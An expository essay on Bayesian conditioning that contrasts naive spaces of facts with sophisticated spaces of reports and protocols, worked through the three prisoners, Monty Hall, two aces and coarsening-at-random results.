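# Conditioning on a fact and conditioning on the report of it: naive and sophisticated probability spaces

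## Conditioning and the three prisoners puzzle

Bayesian probability theory treats a person's opinions as probabilities and updates them by conditioning on new information. Conditioning requires a list of possibilities, and people tend to list only the facts they are curious about, such as who committed a crime. But most information reaches people through a report that somebody chose to make, perhaps when they could have made a different one, so the hearer learns both a fact and that somebody reported it. In *Updating Probabilities* (2003), Grünwald and Halpern call a probability space that holds only the facts "naive" and a larger one that also holds the reports "sophisticated". Conditioning often gives different answers in the two spaces, and they ask when the answers agree. The three prisoners puzzle is one of the simplest cases in which the answers differ.

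### How conditioning works

A woman has lost her keys. They are in the kitchen, the study, the car or the office, and she gives these places the probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Each place is a world, meaning one complete way the facts in question could be, and W is the set of all four. An event is a set of worlds. "The keys are in the house" is the event {kitchen, study}, and its probability is the sum of its worlds' probabilities, 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. For a finite problem like this one, a probability space is W together with the probability of each world.

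Now she learns that the keys are in the house. Call that event E. The probabilities she had beforehand are her prior, the ones she has afterwards are her posterior, and conditioning is the step between them. For any event A, the new probability is

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same step as a procedure. She sets the probability of every world outside E to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The car and the office go to 0, the kitchen goes from 0.4 to 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and the study goes from 0.2 to 1/3. The kitchen is still twice as probable as the study. The entry's reason for keeping this ratio is that E is true in both worlds, so E alone seems to favour neither.

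A partition is a set of events exactly one of which must be true. "In the house" and "not in the house" form a partition. Take the event that the keys are in a room with a desk, which means the study or the office. Its prior is 0.3. If she learns that the keys are in the house, it goes to 0.2/0.6 = 1/3; if she learns that they are not, it goes to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. Weight each posterior by her probability of ending up with it, and the sum is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.3, which is where she started. This is the law of total probability. For any partition E1, ..., En whose members all have positive probability,

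P(A) = P(E1) × P(A given E1) + ... + P(En) × P(A given En).

The prior probability of A is always a weighted average of its possible posterior probabilities. The proof simply splits A along the partition and adds up the probabilities of the pieces.

The rule applies only when E is everything she has just learned, a condition that is easy to overlook. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this the requirement of total evidence in his *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that Carnap placed the requirement in the methodology of induction, which concerns how people should apply conditional probabilities. The probability of a hypothesis given E is a person's fair betting rate only when E is her total relevant evidence.

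Suppose a caller tells the woman that her keys are in the house, on a desk, which leaves only the study. If she conditions on "in the house" alone, she gives the study a probability of 1/3. The event is true and her division is correct, but the answer is wrong because she left out part of what the caller told her.

### The puzzle

Gardner (1959) told roughly this story in *Mathematical Games*, his column in *Scientific American*. Three men, a, b and c, are under sentence of death. The governor draws one name from a hat, pardons that man, and asks the jailer to keep the name secret for several days. Prisoner a hears a rumour of this and asks who was pardoned. When the jailer refuses to say, a asks him to name one of the other two who will die. If b is pardoned, the jailer should name c; if c is pardoned, he should name b; and if a is pardoned, he should toss a coin to choose between the two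 names. The jailer objects that a would learn his own fate by seeing whether he tossed a coin, so a suggests that he answer the next morning. The jailer decides that the answer cannot help a to estimate his chances, and in the morning he names b.

Prisoner a is delighted. Only he or c can now be spared, so he reckons that his chance of living has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. He taps the news along a water pipe to c, who concludes by the same reasoning that his chance has also risen to 1/2.

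The naive space has three worlds, w_a, w_b and w_c, where the subscript marks the prisoner who lives. Each world has a prior probability of 1/3. "b will die" is true in w_a and w_c, so it is the event {w_a, w_c}, with probability 2/3. Conditioning on it gives w_a a probability of (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. If the jailer had named c, the event would have been {w_a, w_b}, and the probability of w_a would also have been 1/2.

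| World | Prior | Posterior on "b will die" | Posterior on "c will die" |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_a (a lives) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w_b (b lives) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| w_c (c lives) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

On its face a has done nothing wrong. The jailer spoke truthfully, a conditioned on a true event, and he got the arithmetic right.

### Why the answer has to be wrong

The problem is in the top row of the table, where a's probability of being pardoned becomes 1/2 whether the jailer names b or c. Since the jailer is certain to name one of them, a could have adopted 1/2 without asking. But b and c could each imagine asking the jailer and reason the same way. All three men would then have a probability of 1/2 of receiving the single pardon, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to 1.

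The law of total probability turns this suspicion into a proof. Let N_b be the event that the jailer names b, and N_c the event that he names c. He gives exactly one name, so N_b and N_c form a partition, and

P(a lives) = P(N_b) × P(a lives given N_b) + P(N_c) × P(a lives given N_c).

If both conditional probabilities are 1/2, the right-hand side is also 1/2, because P(N_b) and P(N_c) sum to 1. But the left-hand side is 1/3, so for at least one of the two names, 1/2 is not the probability that prisoner a should have after hearing it.

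The same check, called the averaging test here, works on any way of updating. It requires a list of possible reports, exactly one of which the agent will receive. The prior should equal the average of the posteriors that the method gives after each report, weighted by the probabilities of the reports. If every posterior lies above the prior, or every one lies below it, no weights can make the average equal the prior, so the method is faulty.

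This test can detect a wrong answer but does not supply the right one. Posteriors of 1/3 after either name would pass. So would 1/2 after one name and 0 after the other, provided that the first name is twice as probable as the second. Gardner's solution argues that the jailer can always find a name to give, so giving one has no influence on a's chances, which stay at 1/3 while c's rise to 2/3. Those figures are right for Gardner's story, but the argument does not establish them. Although a knew all along that one of the others would die and that he would hear a name, he did not know which name. With a different jailer, the particular name could change his chances, though the coin rules that out in Gardner's story.

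Prisoner a misapplied the law of total probability, which requires the events it conditions on to form a partition. He substituted the events "b will die" and "c will die" for the jailer's two possible answers. The answers form a partition, but the events do not, because both are true in w_a. Each has probability 2/3, so their probabilities add up to 4/3. In the example of the woman looking for her keys, "in the house" and "not in the house" could not both be true, so there was no need to distinguish conditioning on the fact from conditioning on the report of it. Prisoner a cannot correct his mistake within his three-world space, because if the jailer tosses a coin to choose between b and c in w_a, none of the eight sets of worlds is the event that the jailer names b.

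### From Bertrand's boxes to Monty Hall

The averaging test predates the three prisoners puzzle. In *Calcul des probabilités* (1889), the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described three boxes with two drawers each. One box holds two gold coins, one holds two silver coins, and one holds a coin of each metal. Someone picks a box at random, so the probability that it is the mixed one is 1/3, and then opens a drawer. Bayesian Spectacles' *Literal and Liberal Translations of Bertrand's Box Paradox* translates the next step as "Whatever coin one finds, only two cases remain possible". The probability of the mixed box therefore appears to be 1/2. Bertrand asked how opening a drawer could raise the probability, and concluded that the reasoning must be wrong. He explained that the two remaining cases are not equally probable.

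Allen Downey, in *Bertrand's Boxes*, objects that Bertrand was right for the wrong reason, since opening a drawer can change a probability. Downey's example gives each box three drawers, with three gold coins in one box, three silver in another, and two gold and one silver in the last. Finding gold raises the probability of the mixed box from 1/3 to 2/5, and finding silver lowers it to 1/4. Gold turns up with probability 5/9 and silver with probability 4/9, so the average is 5/9 × 2/5 + 4/9 × 1/4 = 1/3, the original probability. A probability can therefore rise on one result if it falls on another. Bertrand's objection still holds because he wrote "whatever coin one finds", and in the faulty reasoning both gold and silver raise the probability.

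When Gardner printed the prisoners puzzle seventy years later, he described it as "now making the rounds". He set it beside a problem that asks for the probability that a Mr Smith's two children are both boys, given that at least one is. If somebody picked the family at random from all two-child families with at least one boy, the probability is 1/3. But suppose that an informant picks any two-child family at random and truthfully says either "at least one is a boy" or "at least one is a girl", choosing between the statements with equal probability if both are true. Then the probability that both children are of the sex he mentions is 1/2. Naive conditioning still gives 1/3, which fails the averaging test because the prior probability that the children are of the same sex is 1/2, and conditioning on either statement would lower it to 1/3.

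The Monty Hall problem has the same structure as the prisoners puzzle, with a car in place of the pardon and three doors in place of the three men. After the contestant picks a door, a game-show host opens one of the other two and shows a goat. Steve Selvin posed the problem in *The American Statistician* in February 1975, with boxes and a set of car keys, and answered that the contestant should trade. Several readers wrote in to say he was wrong. In his August reply, *On the Monty Hall Problem*, Selvin (1975) said his solution assumed that the host knows where the keys are and chooses at random when he could open either of two boxes. On those assumptions, the contestant's box still has a 1/3 probability of holding the keys, and trading wins with probability 2/3.

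The Monty Hall problem became famous in September 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's question about it in *Parade* magazine and told contestants to switch. *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991), in the *New York Times*, reported that by her estimate she received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing with her. Close to 1,000 of the critical letters came from people who signed themselves as PhDs. Robert Sachs, a professor of mathematics at George Mason University, stated the naive update plainly when he wrote that showing one door to be a loser changes the probability of each remaining door to 1/2. He later graciously retracted the claim.

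Tierney also took the problem to Monty Hall, the host of the real show, and played it with him at Hall's dining table. Sticking with the first door won 4 cars in 10 rounds, and switching won 8 in 10. Then Hall reread the column and noticed that it didn't require the host to open a second door or offer a switch. From then on he offered the switch only when Tierney had picked the car, so switching lost every time. The statistician Persi Diaconis told Tierney that, strictly, "the question cannot be answered without knowing the motivation of the host".

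In either of Hall's games, a guest who picks door 1 can be shown a goat behind door 3 and offered door 2. The probability that the car is behind door 2 is 2/3 if Hall must always open a door with a goat and make the offer (choosing at random if he has two goats to pick from), and 0 if he makes the offer only to guests who have already picked the car. A space whose only worlds are the three positions of the car gives door 2 a posterior of 1/2 in both games, because the guest learns the same fact about door 3. What must a probability space contain for conditioning to give the right answer?

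## Reports, protocols and the enlarged space

The enlarged space has to contain the reports the agent might receive as well as the facts. Grünwald and Halpern build such a space out of runs. In the simplest case, a run is a pair (w, U), where w is the actual world and U is the report the agent receives. They write a report as the set of worlds in which it is true, so the jailer's "b will die" becomes {w_a, w_c}. Their general definition lets a run hold a sequence of reports, which is needed for a game in which the host opens several doors one after another, but one report is enough for the prisoners problem.

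The agent also needs a list, O, of the reports she could receive. The list can leave out most sets of worlds. Prisoner a will never hear {w_b, w_c}, for example, because that would tell him he is going to die, and the jailer has refused to discuss his fate.

Two variables distinguish the fact from the report: X_W is the actual world in a run, and X_O is the report the agent receives in it. "X_W is in U" then means that U is true, while "X_O = U" means that somebody told the agent U. The naive space contains only events of the first kind. Grünwald and Halpern assume that reports are accurate, so a run (w, U) exists only if w belongs to U; false reports would need further runs. Under that assumption, the agent can infer that U is true from hearing it, but U can be true without her hearing it, since the speaker may report something else.

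The speaker's rule for choosing what to say is the protocol. It gives the probability of each report in each world, and it may involve chance, like the coin in Gardner's story. The probability of a run is the naive prior of its world multiplied by the probability of the report in that world:

P(w, U) = P(w) × P(U given w).

The probabilities of all the runs that share a world w add up to P(w), because the probabilities of the possible reports in that world sum to 1. Moving to the sophisticated space therefore leaves the agent's opinions about the facts unchanged and adds opinions about the speaker. Many different protocols fit the same naive prior.

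### The jailer's four runs

Let p be the probability that the jailer names b in the world where a lives. In the other two worlds he has no choice of name, so there are four runs.

| World | The jailer's report | Probability of the run |
|---|---|---|
| w_a (a lives) | "b will die" | p/3 |
| w_a (a lives) | "c will die" | (1 − p)/3 |
| w_b (b lives) | "c will die" | 1/3 |
| w_c (c lives) | "b will die" | 1/3 |

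Suppose that a hears "b will die". Two runs contain that report, with probabilities p/3 and 1/3, and a lives in only the first of them. So

P(a lives given that the jailer names b) = (p/3) / (p/3 + 1/3) = p/(1 + p).

The same steps give a chance of (1 − p)/(2 − p) if the jailer names c.

| What the jailer does in w_a | p | a's chance on hearing "b" | a's chance on hearing "c" |
|---|---|---|---|
| always names c | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
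| tosses a coin | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| always names b | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Gardner's coin sets p at 1/2, so a's chance stays at 1/3 and c's chance, which is 1/(1 + p), rises to 2/3. If p is 0, the jailer names b only when he has to, so a is certain to die if he hears "b". If p is 1, the naive figure of 1/2 is correct when a hears "b", but hearing "c" would mean he is certain to die. Every row passes the averaging test. Grünwald and Halpern tell the story without a coin and note that this leaves p open, so a's chance on hearing "b" could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

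The larger space helps a only if he conditions on the right event in it. The event "b will die" is true in three of the four runs, which have a total probability of 2/3. The runs among them in which a lives have a total probability of 1/3, so conditioning on the fact that b will die gives him 1/2 again, whatever p is. The problem is that this event includes the run in which a lives and the jailer names c, since b dies in that run too. Having just heard the jailer name b, a knows that this run did not happen.

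Counting cases gives the same result. Imagine 600 repetitions of Gardner's story in which each man lives 200 times and the coin lands heads half the time. Prisoner b dies in 400 of them, and a lives in 200 of those, or 1/2. The jailer names b in 300 of them, and a lives in 100 of those, or 1/3. Both are correct conditional frequencies, but 1/3 is the one that applies when a has just heard the jailer name b, because his case is then one of the 300.

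A person who takes probabilities to be opinions needs the distinction just as much. Prisoner a then has opinions about the jailer as well as about the pardon, and after the jailer speaks he should use his opinion about the pardon given that the jailer said what he did. Grünwald and Halpern illustrate this with Monty Hall, where the probabilities could be a contestant's own opinions about the host or frequencies she collected by watching the show for many weeks. The source of p differs between the two readings, but the formula is the same.

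The list of reports must also cover cases where the speaker does nothing. When Hall offered Tierney a switch only after a correct pick, he made no offer in the runs where Tierney picked wrong. Someone who leaves those runs out will think the offer carries no information.

The sophisticated space can be very large. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, each world records which of 100 people have a disease, so there are 2^100 worlds. If a report could be any non-empty set of those worlds, there would be 2^(2^100) − 1 possible reports, far too many to write down a protocol for. This is a good reason to work in the naive space when it is safe to do so.

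### The two aces

Gardner told his readers how the jailer chooses which prisoner to name. Tellings of the two aces puzzle usually omit the protocol, and two ordinary protocols give different answers for the same report.

A woman draws two cards from a deck of four: the ace and deuce of spades and the ace and deuce of hearts. She has one of six equally probable hands. Five of them contain an ace and one contains both aces, so if she truthfully answers yes to "do you have an ace?", the probability that she has both is 1/5. She then adds that she has the ace of spades. Three hands contain that card and one of them contains both aces, so naive conditioning gives 1/3.

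The suit seems irrelevant, since the same count would have given 1/3 if she had named the ace of hearts. She must hold at least one of the two aces, so her listener could apparently go from 1/5 to 1/3 just by imagining that she named a suit, much as prisoner a could have adopted 1/2 without asking the jailer.

Grünwald and Halpern cite a 1965 paper by Freund for the puzzle, but a version was in print by April 1957. Scientific American's *Mind-Bending Probability Paradoxes* uses a jack and a deuce where Freund has two deuces, and gets probabilities of 1/5 and 1/3 by counting hands.

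Suppose first that the listener asks, "Do you have the ace of spades?" The woman says yes with all three hands that contain it and no with the others. Her yes is therefore equivalent to her having the card, and 1/3 is the correct probability that she has both aces. This answer passes the averaging test because she might have said no. Of the five hands with an ace, three lead to a yes and two to a no. The probability of both aces is 1/3 after a yes and 0 after a no, so the average is 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 0 = 1/5.

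Suppose instead that the listener asks her to name an ace she holds, and that she picks one at random if she has both. The hand with both aces has a probability of 1/6, but she names spades with it only half the time, so that run has a probability of 1/12. The two hands that pair the ace of spades with a deuce have a probability of 1/6 each, and with them she always names spades. The probability of both aces is then

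(1/12) / (1/12 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 1/5,

which is where the listener was before she named the suit. A commenter in *drawing two aces*, an online discussion of the puzzle, reaches 1/5 in the same way, by noting that her answer makes each hand with one ace twice as probable as the hand with two.

More generally, let q be the probability that she names spades when she holds both aces. If she names spades, the probability that she holds both is q/(2 + q). A random choice has q = 1/2 and gives 1/5. If she always prefers spades, q = 1 and the answer is 1/3, the same as for the direct question, because she names spades with exactly the hands that would have made her answer yes. If she always prefers hearts, q = 0 and the answer is 0, because she never names spades when she holds both. The general condition for the naive space to agree with the sophisticated one on a report is that she is equally likely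 to make the report with every hand that makes it true.

Naive conditioning can also err in either direction. Alice tosses two coins, hides one under each hand, and truthfully tells Bob that the left coin is heads. Conditioning on that fact gives a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. But as *using bayesian reasoning to resolve probability paradoxes* explains, Bob has to consider how Alice decides what to say. If she would say this only when both coins were heads, the probability is 1. If she picks a hand at random and describes the coin under it, the probability is 1/2. If she looks for a head to point to, and picks a hand at random when both are heads, it is 1/3. If she might also have made other kinds of remark, such as "both coins landed the same", Bob would need to add them to his list of possible reports before calculating anything.

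### Shafer's case for a protocol

If the answer depends so heavily on the protocol, someone who has no idea what the protocol is may not be justified in conditioning at all. In *Comment*, the statistician Shafer (2021) restates an argument for this from his 1985 article "Conditional Probability". He holds that conditioning on an event is legitimate only if a protocol had identified that event in advance as one of the things the person might learn.

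Shafer pictures a protocol as a tree. A woman makes a series of yes-or-no observations, and the tree branches at each one. A complete history is a path from the start to one of the ends. With three observations there are 8 paths and 2^8 = 256 sets of paths, each of which is an event with a probability. But the tree has only 15 points, counting the start and the eight ends, and each point represents one possible state of her information. "Exactly two of the three answers were yes" is an event whose probability she can calculate, but she will never have learned that and nothing else. He concludes that a method for updating on arbitrary events is "illusory".

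The tree rests on an argument about bets. In the eighteenth century, Abraham de Moivre considered games in which one event happens first and the players then bet on a second. Suppose that prisoner a bets at even odds that he will live, with the bet called off unless b dies. The bet is fair, because a wins it in w_a, loses it in w_c, and gets his money back in w_b. If the prison always began by announcing whether b would live or die, the bet would still be fair after an announcement that b would die, and 1/2 would be the right probability for a to adopt.

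In Gardner's story, a learns of b's death from a jailer who might have named c instead. The bet's only condition is that b die, so it takes effect in three runs. In two of them, each with probability 1/6, a wins, and in the third, with probability 1/3, he loses. When the jailer names b, this rules out the winning run in which he names c, and a is now twice as likely to lose as to win. The bet was fair when a made it but is now unfavorable, even though its condition has been met.

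Thomas Bayes had a further argument for conditioning, meant for someone who learns that B has happened when the outcome of A is already settled but unknown to her. Shafer recalled in 2016 that he first doubted this argument in a seminar in 1972. He thought it required an extra judgement that her learning of B was independent of the uncertainties in a bet on A. Prisoner a cannot make that judgement, because the jailer tosses his coin only if a is going to live.

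The dispute reached philosophers through the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*. Shafer set out his view there in *A subjective interpretation of conditional probability* (1983), and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reply, *Shafer on conditional probability* (1983), appeared directly after it.

Shafer reports a common Bayesian answer, that people should condition on everything they have learned, including the fact that they learned it. He replies that this concedes the need for a protocol. If the woman's learning B is to be an event in her probability space, the space must already specify what she will and will not learn at every stage, and that specification is a protocol. He calls it deceptive to leave the protocol implicit, because once someone asks for a probability model of the whole learning process, "it becomes obvious that the demand often cannot be satisfied".

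Grünwald and Halpern take from the same article the more constructive lesson that people who fall for these puzzles are conditioning in the wrong space. They also credit a 1993 paper by Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle with this diagnosis. Halpern and Tuttle wrote about computer systems in which some choices are random and others have no probabilities. They treat the choices without probabilities as the moves of an adversary, and build a separate probability space for each way the adversary might play. The two aces puzzle gives no probability for which question the listener asks, so on their approach it has a separate space for each protocol. The correct answer is 1/3 if the listener asks about the ace of spades and 1/5 if the listener asks for the name of an ace. Without a protocol, the puzzle has no single answer.

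In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Shafer retells the prisoners puzzle with a prisoner called Art and a guard who names a man who will go free. Shafer argues that if Art has no evidence about how the guard would choose between two names, he "has no way of making a good Bayesian argument". This seems right, because an opinion without evidence is a poor basis for a confident 1/3, though a convinced Bayesian would answer that Art can have an opinion about the guard as easily as about anything else.

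Shafer relaxes the rule for everyday reasoning, where he allows people to condition without a protocol if they can assume that no systematic bias affected the choice of information. The guard's choice fails this test, because whichever man he names, Art is always among those who might still be executed. Shafer would like to say more exactly what makes a choice free of systematic bias, but the only obvious way he can find is to specify a chance mechanism that selects the information, and that mechanism would itself be a protocol. This is awkward for the relaxed rule, because people have only their own judgement to decide when it applies.

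### Choosing which truths to tell

Shafer warns that someone who conditions on whatever information comes along is open "perhaps even to manipulation by those supplying the information". Unlike the jailer, who had nothing to gain from his choice of name, many speakers have something to gain from what they choose to say, and they can mislead a naive listener without lying.

A dealer puts a used car through three tests. A sound car passes each test independently with probability 0.8, and a bad car with probability 0.4. A buyer thinks the car is equally likely to be sound or bad. The dealer tells him, truthfully, that it passed the brake test. Naive conditioning gives a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3 that the car is sound. This is correct if the buyer asked about the brakes, or if the dealer decided before the tests to report that result whatever it was.

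But perhaps the dealer looked at all three results and mentioned one pass, picking at random if there were several. A sound car passes at least one test with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and a bad car with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. The three tests are alike, so the pass he mentions is equally likely to be any of them. The probability that the car is sound is then 0.992/(0.992 + 0.784), or about 0.56. With thirty tests, almost any car would pass at least one, so hearing about a pass would leave the buyer's probability that the car is sound at about 1/2.

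A dealer who mentions every pass and no failures unintentionally reveals the failures too. If he mentions only the brakes, the car must have failed the other two tests. A sound car produces that pattern with probability 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144. The probability that the car is sound therefore drops to about 0.18, although the dealer makes the same true statement in all three cases.

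In the averaging test, the dealer who mentions a single pass gains from a naive buyer by raising the buyer's average probability above 0.5. The dealer has a pass to mention for about 89 cars in 100, and each mention raises the buyer's probability to 2/3. Even if the buyer takes silence to mean three failures and drops to 0.04 for the other 11 cars, the buyer's average is about 0.6. A buyer who knows the protocol and conditions on the report goes up to 0.56 or down to 0.04, and averages exactly 0.5. The dealer can still influence this buyer's probability for a particular car, but by the law of total probability, no choice of which results to mention will raise it on average.

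Statisticians face the same problem when researchers publish some of their results and leave out others. Dawid and Dickey wrote about it in "Likelihood and Bayesian Inference from Selectively Reported Data" (1977). Eliezer Yudkowsky explained it to a general audience in his blog post *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), using the example of a salesman trying to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The salesman truthfully points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The buyer has to allow for whatever the salesman chose not to mention.

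A speaker's motives matter only through their effect on the protocol. If a dealer must read out the brake test result whether the car passed or failed, the dealer's eagerness to sell does not harm a naive buyer.

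## When conditioning on the fact and on the report agree

The general rule behind the two aces puzzle is that naive conditioning on a report is correct when the speaker is equally likely to make that report in every world where it is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, or CAR. The report is a "coarsening" because it gives a set of worlds that contains the actual one, rather than the actual world itself. "At random" means that the probability of the report is the same whichever world in that set is actual.

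### Four forms of one condition

Let U be a report that the speaker makes with positive probability, and let w and w′ be any worlds in U with positive prior probability. Grünwald and Halpern prove that four statements about U are equivalent, and credit the result to Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997), in *Coarsening at random*.

- Hearing U leads to the naive posterior: P(X_W = w given X_O = U) = P(X_W = w given X_W is in U).
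- Given that U is true, the event that the speaker reports U is independent of the event that w is the actual world.
- The report is as probable in w as it is in U as a whole: P(X_O = U given X_W = w) = P(X_O = U given X_W is in U).
- The report is equally probable in any two worlds of U: P(X_O = U given X_W = w) = P(X_O = U given X_W = w′).

The last form is the easiest to check because it concerns only the protocol. To see that it leads to the naive posterior, suppose that the speaker reports U with the same probability k in every world of U. The run (w, U) then has probability k × P(w). Adding up these runs gives the probability of hearing U, which is k × P(U). So

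P(w given the report U) = (k × P(w)) / (k × P(U)) = P(w)/P(U).

The k cancels, so it doesn't matter whether the speaker makes the report often or rarely. Conversely, suppose the two posteriors agree. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the report in w is P(w given the report U) × P(the report U) / P(w). The first factor equals P(w)/P(U) because the posteriors agree, so the probability of the report is P(the report U)/P(U), which is the same for every w in U.

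The proof leaves out worlds with a prior of zero. Gill and colleagues included them, requiring equal probabilities in every world of U, and wrongly claimed that this stronger condition was also equivalent to getting the naive posterior. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability for categorical data*, traced the error to a use of Bayes' theorem on events of probability zero. In one of Jaeger's examples, three worlds have priors of 1/2, 0 and 1/2. In the first world the speaker says "first or second" with probability 2/3, and in the third world "second or third" with probability 2/3. Otherwise the speaker says only that it is one of the three. Naive conditioning gives the right answer every time, but the stronger condition cannot hold. All three reports are true in the second world, and their probabilities there would have to add up to 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 5/3. A listener has no reason to care what the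 speaker would say in a world she has ruled out, so only the weaker condition matters for updating.

A protocol satisfies CAR if the condition holds for every report the speaker might make. Requiring it for only one report would be too weak. For example, a jailer who always names b when a is spared meets the condition for "b will die" but badly fails it for "c will die".

### A tactful jailer and a blunt one

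Gardner's jailer never tells the man who asks, prisoner a, that he is going to die. If c is spared, the jailer can only name b, so he does so with probability 1. CAR then requires him to name b with probability 1 when a is spared, since "b will die" is true in that world too. If b is spared, he can only name c, so by the same reasoning he must name c with probability 1 when a is spared. He gives only one name, so he cannot do both. Whatever he does when a is spared, naive conditioning will be wrong for at least one of his answers.

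Now imagine a blunt jailer. When anyone asks him to name a man who will die, he tosses a fair coin to choose between the two condemned men, even if one of them is asking.

| World | Names a | Names b | Names c |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_a (a lives) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w_b (b lives) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| w_c (c lives) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose a asks and hears "b will die". The blunt jailer says this with probability 1/2 if a is spared and with probability 1/2 if c is spared, so the report satisfies CAR and a's chance of living is 1/2. If a taps the news to c, then c is also right to adopt 1/2. The answer passes the averaging test because a had a 1/3 chance of hearing his own name, so his average chance of living is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

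Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, makes the same point with a variant of the Monty Hall problem. A contestant has privately chosen door A, but before she can say so, the host opens door B, which hides a goat. She assumes that his decision to open a door had nothing to do with where the prize is, and that he tossed a coin to choose between the two doors without it. Doors A and C then each have probability 1/2, so she gains nothing by switching. If she had announced her choice first and the host had been required to avoid her door, switching would have won with probability 2/3. She sees a goat behind door B in both games, but the host could have opened door A only in the game where she kept quiet.

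### Reports that never overlap

Grünwald and Halpern prove that a listener who knows nothing about the protocol can be sure naive conditioning will work if and only if no two of the possible reports can both be true.

If the possible reports are pairwise disjoint, only one of them is true in any given world, and an accurate speaker has to make it. Each report then has probability 1 in every world where it is true, so CAR holds for any prior. Now suppose that two different reports, U and U′, share a world w. At least one of them, say U, contains a world v that the other lacks. A speaker could report U′ in w and U in v. The report U then has probability 0 in w and 1 in v, so CAR fails if both worlds have a positive prior. Therefore, whenever two reports overlap, some protocol makes the naive answer wrong.

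The woman looking for her keys had this guarantee when the only possible reports were "in the house" and "not in the house". Arguments that conditioning is the most accurate way to update usually assume such a partition too.

The guarantee also shows that conditioning in the sophisticated space is safe. When a listener hears U, she learns only that she is in one of the runs that contain U, so she is again conditioning on a set of possibilities. Jaeger asks in *Ignorability for categorical data* whether she needs a third, larger space to describe how she learned this, and answers no. Each run contains a single report, so the set of runs in which she hears "b" cannot overlap the set in which she hears "c".

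CAR is almost impossible to satisfy with two overlapping reports. Suppose that the speaker sometimes makes each of two reports, U1 and U2, and that the probability of both being true is more than 0 but less than 1. Then in some world only one of them is true, say U1, and the speaker has to report it. CAR therefore requires the speaker to report U1 with probability 1 wherever it is true, including the worlds where U2 is also true. The probability of reporting U2 in those worlds is then 0, so CAR requires it to be 0 everywhere. This contradicts the assumption that the speaker sometimes reports U2.

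The only exceptions are degenerate cases. The overlap can have probability 0, which makes the reports effectively disjoint, or probability 1, which means the listener was already certain that both reports were true.

This argument covers most of the classic puzzles. The tactful jailer's two answers are both true if a is spared, which has probability 1/3. A woman who holds at least one ace and has to name one can truthfully say "spades" or "hearts" if she holds both, which has probability 1/5. Gardner's informant can say "at least one is a boy" or "at least one is a girl", and both are true of half of all two-child families. In each case, no way of choosing between true statements makes naive conditioning right for both.

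### A test with zeros and ones

With three or more possible reports, Grünwald and Halpern turn the question into a set of linear equations. They group the worlds by which reports are true in them, then build a matrix with a row for each group that has positive probability and a column for each report. Each entry is 1 if the report is true in that group and 0 if it is false.

If CAR holds, the speaker makes each report with the same probability in every world where it is true. The speaker makes exactly one true report in each world, so in every row the probabilities of the reports marked 1 must add up to 1. If no set of non-negative numbers, one for each report, meets this condition in every row, then no protocol satisfies CAR. Any set that does meet it defines a protocol that satisfies CAR.

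Let g_b and g_c be the numbers for the tactful jailer's reports "b will die" and "c will die". His matrix and the equations it leads to are:

| World | "b will die" | "c will die" | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_a | 1 | 1 | g_b + g_c = 1 |
| w_b | 0 | 1 | g_c = 1 |
| w_c | 1 | 0 | g_b = 1 |

These have no solution. The blunt jailer has a third report, "a will die", and each pair of his reports overlaps in one world:

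| World | "a will die" | "b will die" | "c will die" | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_a | 0 | 1 | 1 | g_b + g_c = 1 |
| w_b | 1 | 0 | 1 | g_a + g_c = 1 |
| w_c | 1 | 1 | 0 | g_a + g_b = 1 |

Subtracting the equation for w_b from the one for w_a gives g_b = g_a, and subtracting the equation for w_c from the one for w_b gives g_c = g_b. All three numbers are equal, so each is 1/2, and the fair coin is the only protocol that works. Suppose the blunt jailer names b with probability 0.6 when a is spared, but tosses a fair coin in the other two worlds. If he says "b", a's chance of living is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55. If he says "c", it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.44.

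The prior affects these equations only by determining which rows to include. Grünwald and Halpern find this remarkable, because it means that for a given set of rows either no prior is compatible with CAR or all of them are. If the governor had favoured a, so that the three men had chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the coin would still make naive conditioning correct. On hearing "b will die", we would raise a's chance to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. The frequencies of the reports are more constrained. The blunt jailer makes each report half as often as it is true, so he can never make any one of them more than half the time.

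A small change to the possibilities can ruin the solution. Suppose the governor might pardon nobody. All three reports are true in that world, so its row is all 1s, and the three numbers, each 1/2, add up to 3/2 instead of 1. If the four outcomes are equally probable and the jailer picks one of the three names at random when everyone is to die, then after the jailer says "b", a's chance of living is (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/8 + 1/12) = 3/8, whereas naive conditioning gives 1/3.

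Jaeger gives a shortcut for spotting such failures without solving anything, which is to find two possible worlds where every report true in the first is also true in the second, and the second has at least one more true report. The reports the two worlds share have probabilities that add up to 1, so the extra report must have probability 0. The world with no pardon and w_a are such a pair, in that order, as are w_a and w_c for the tactful jailer.

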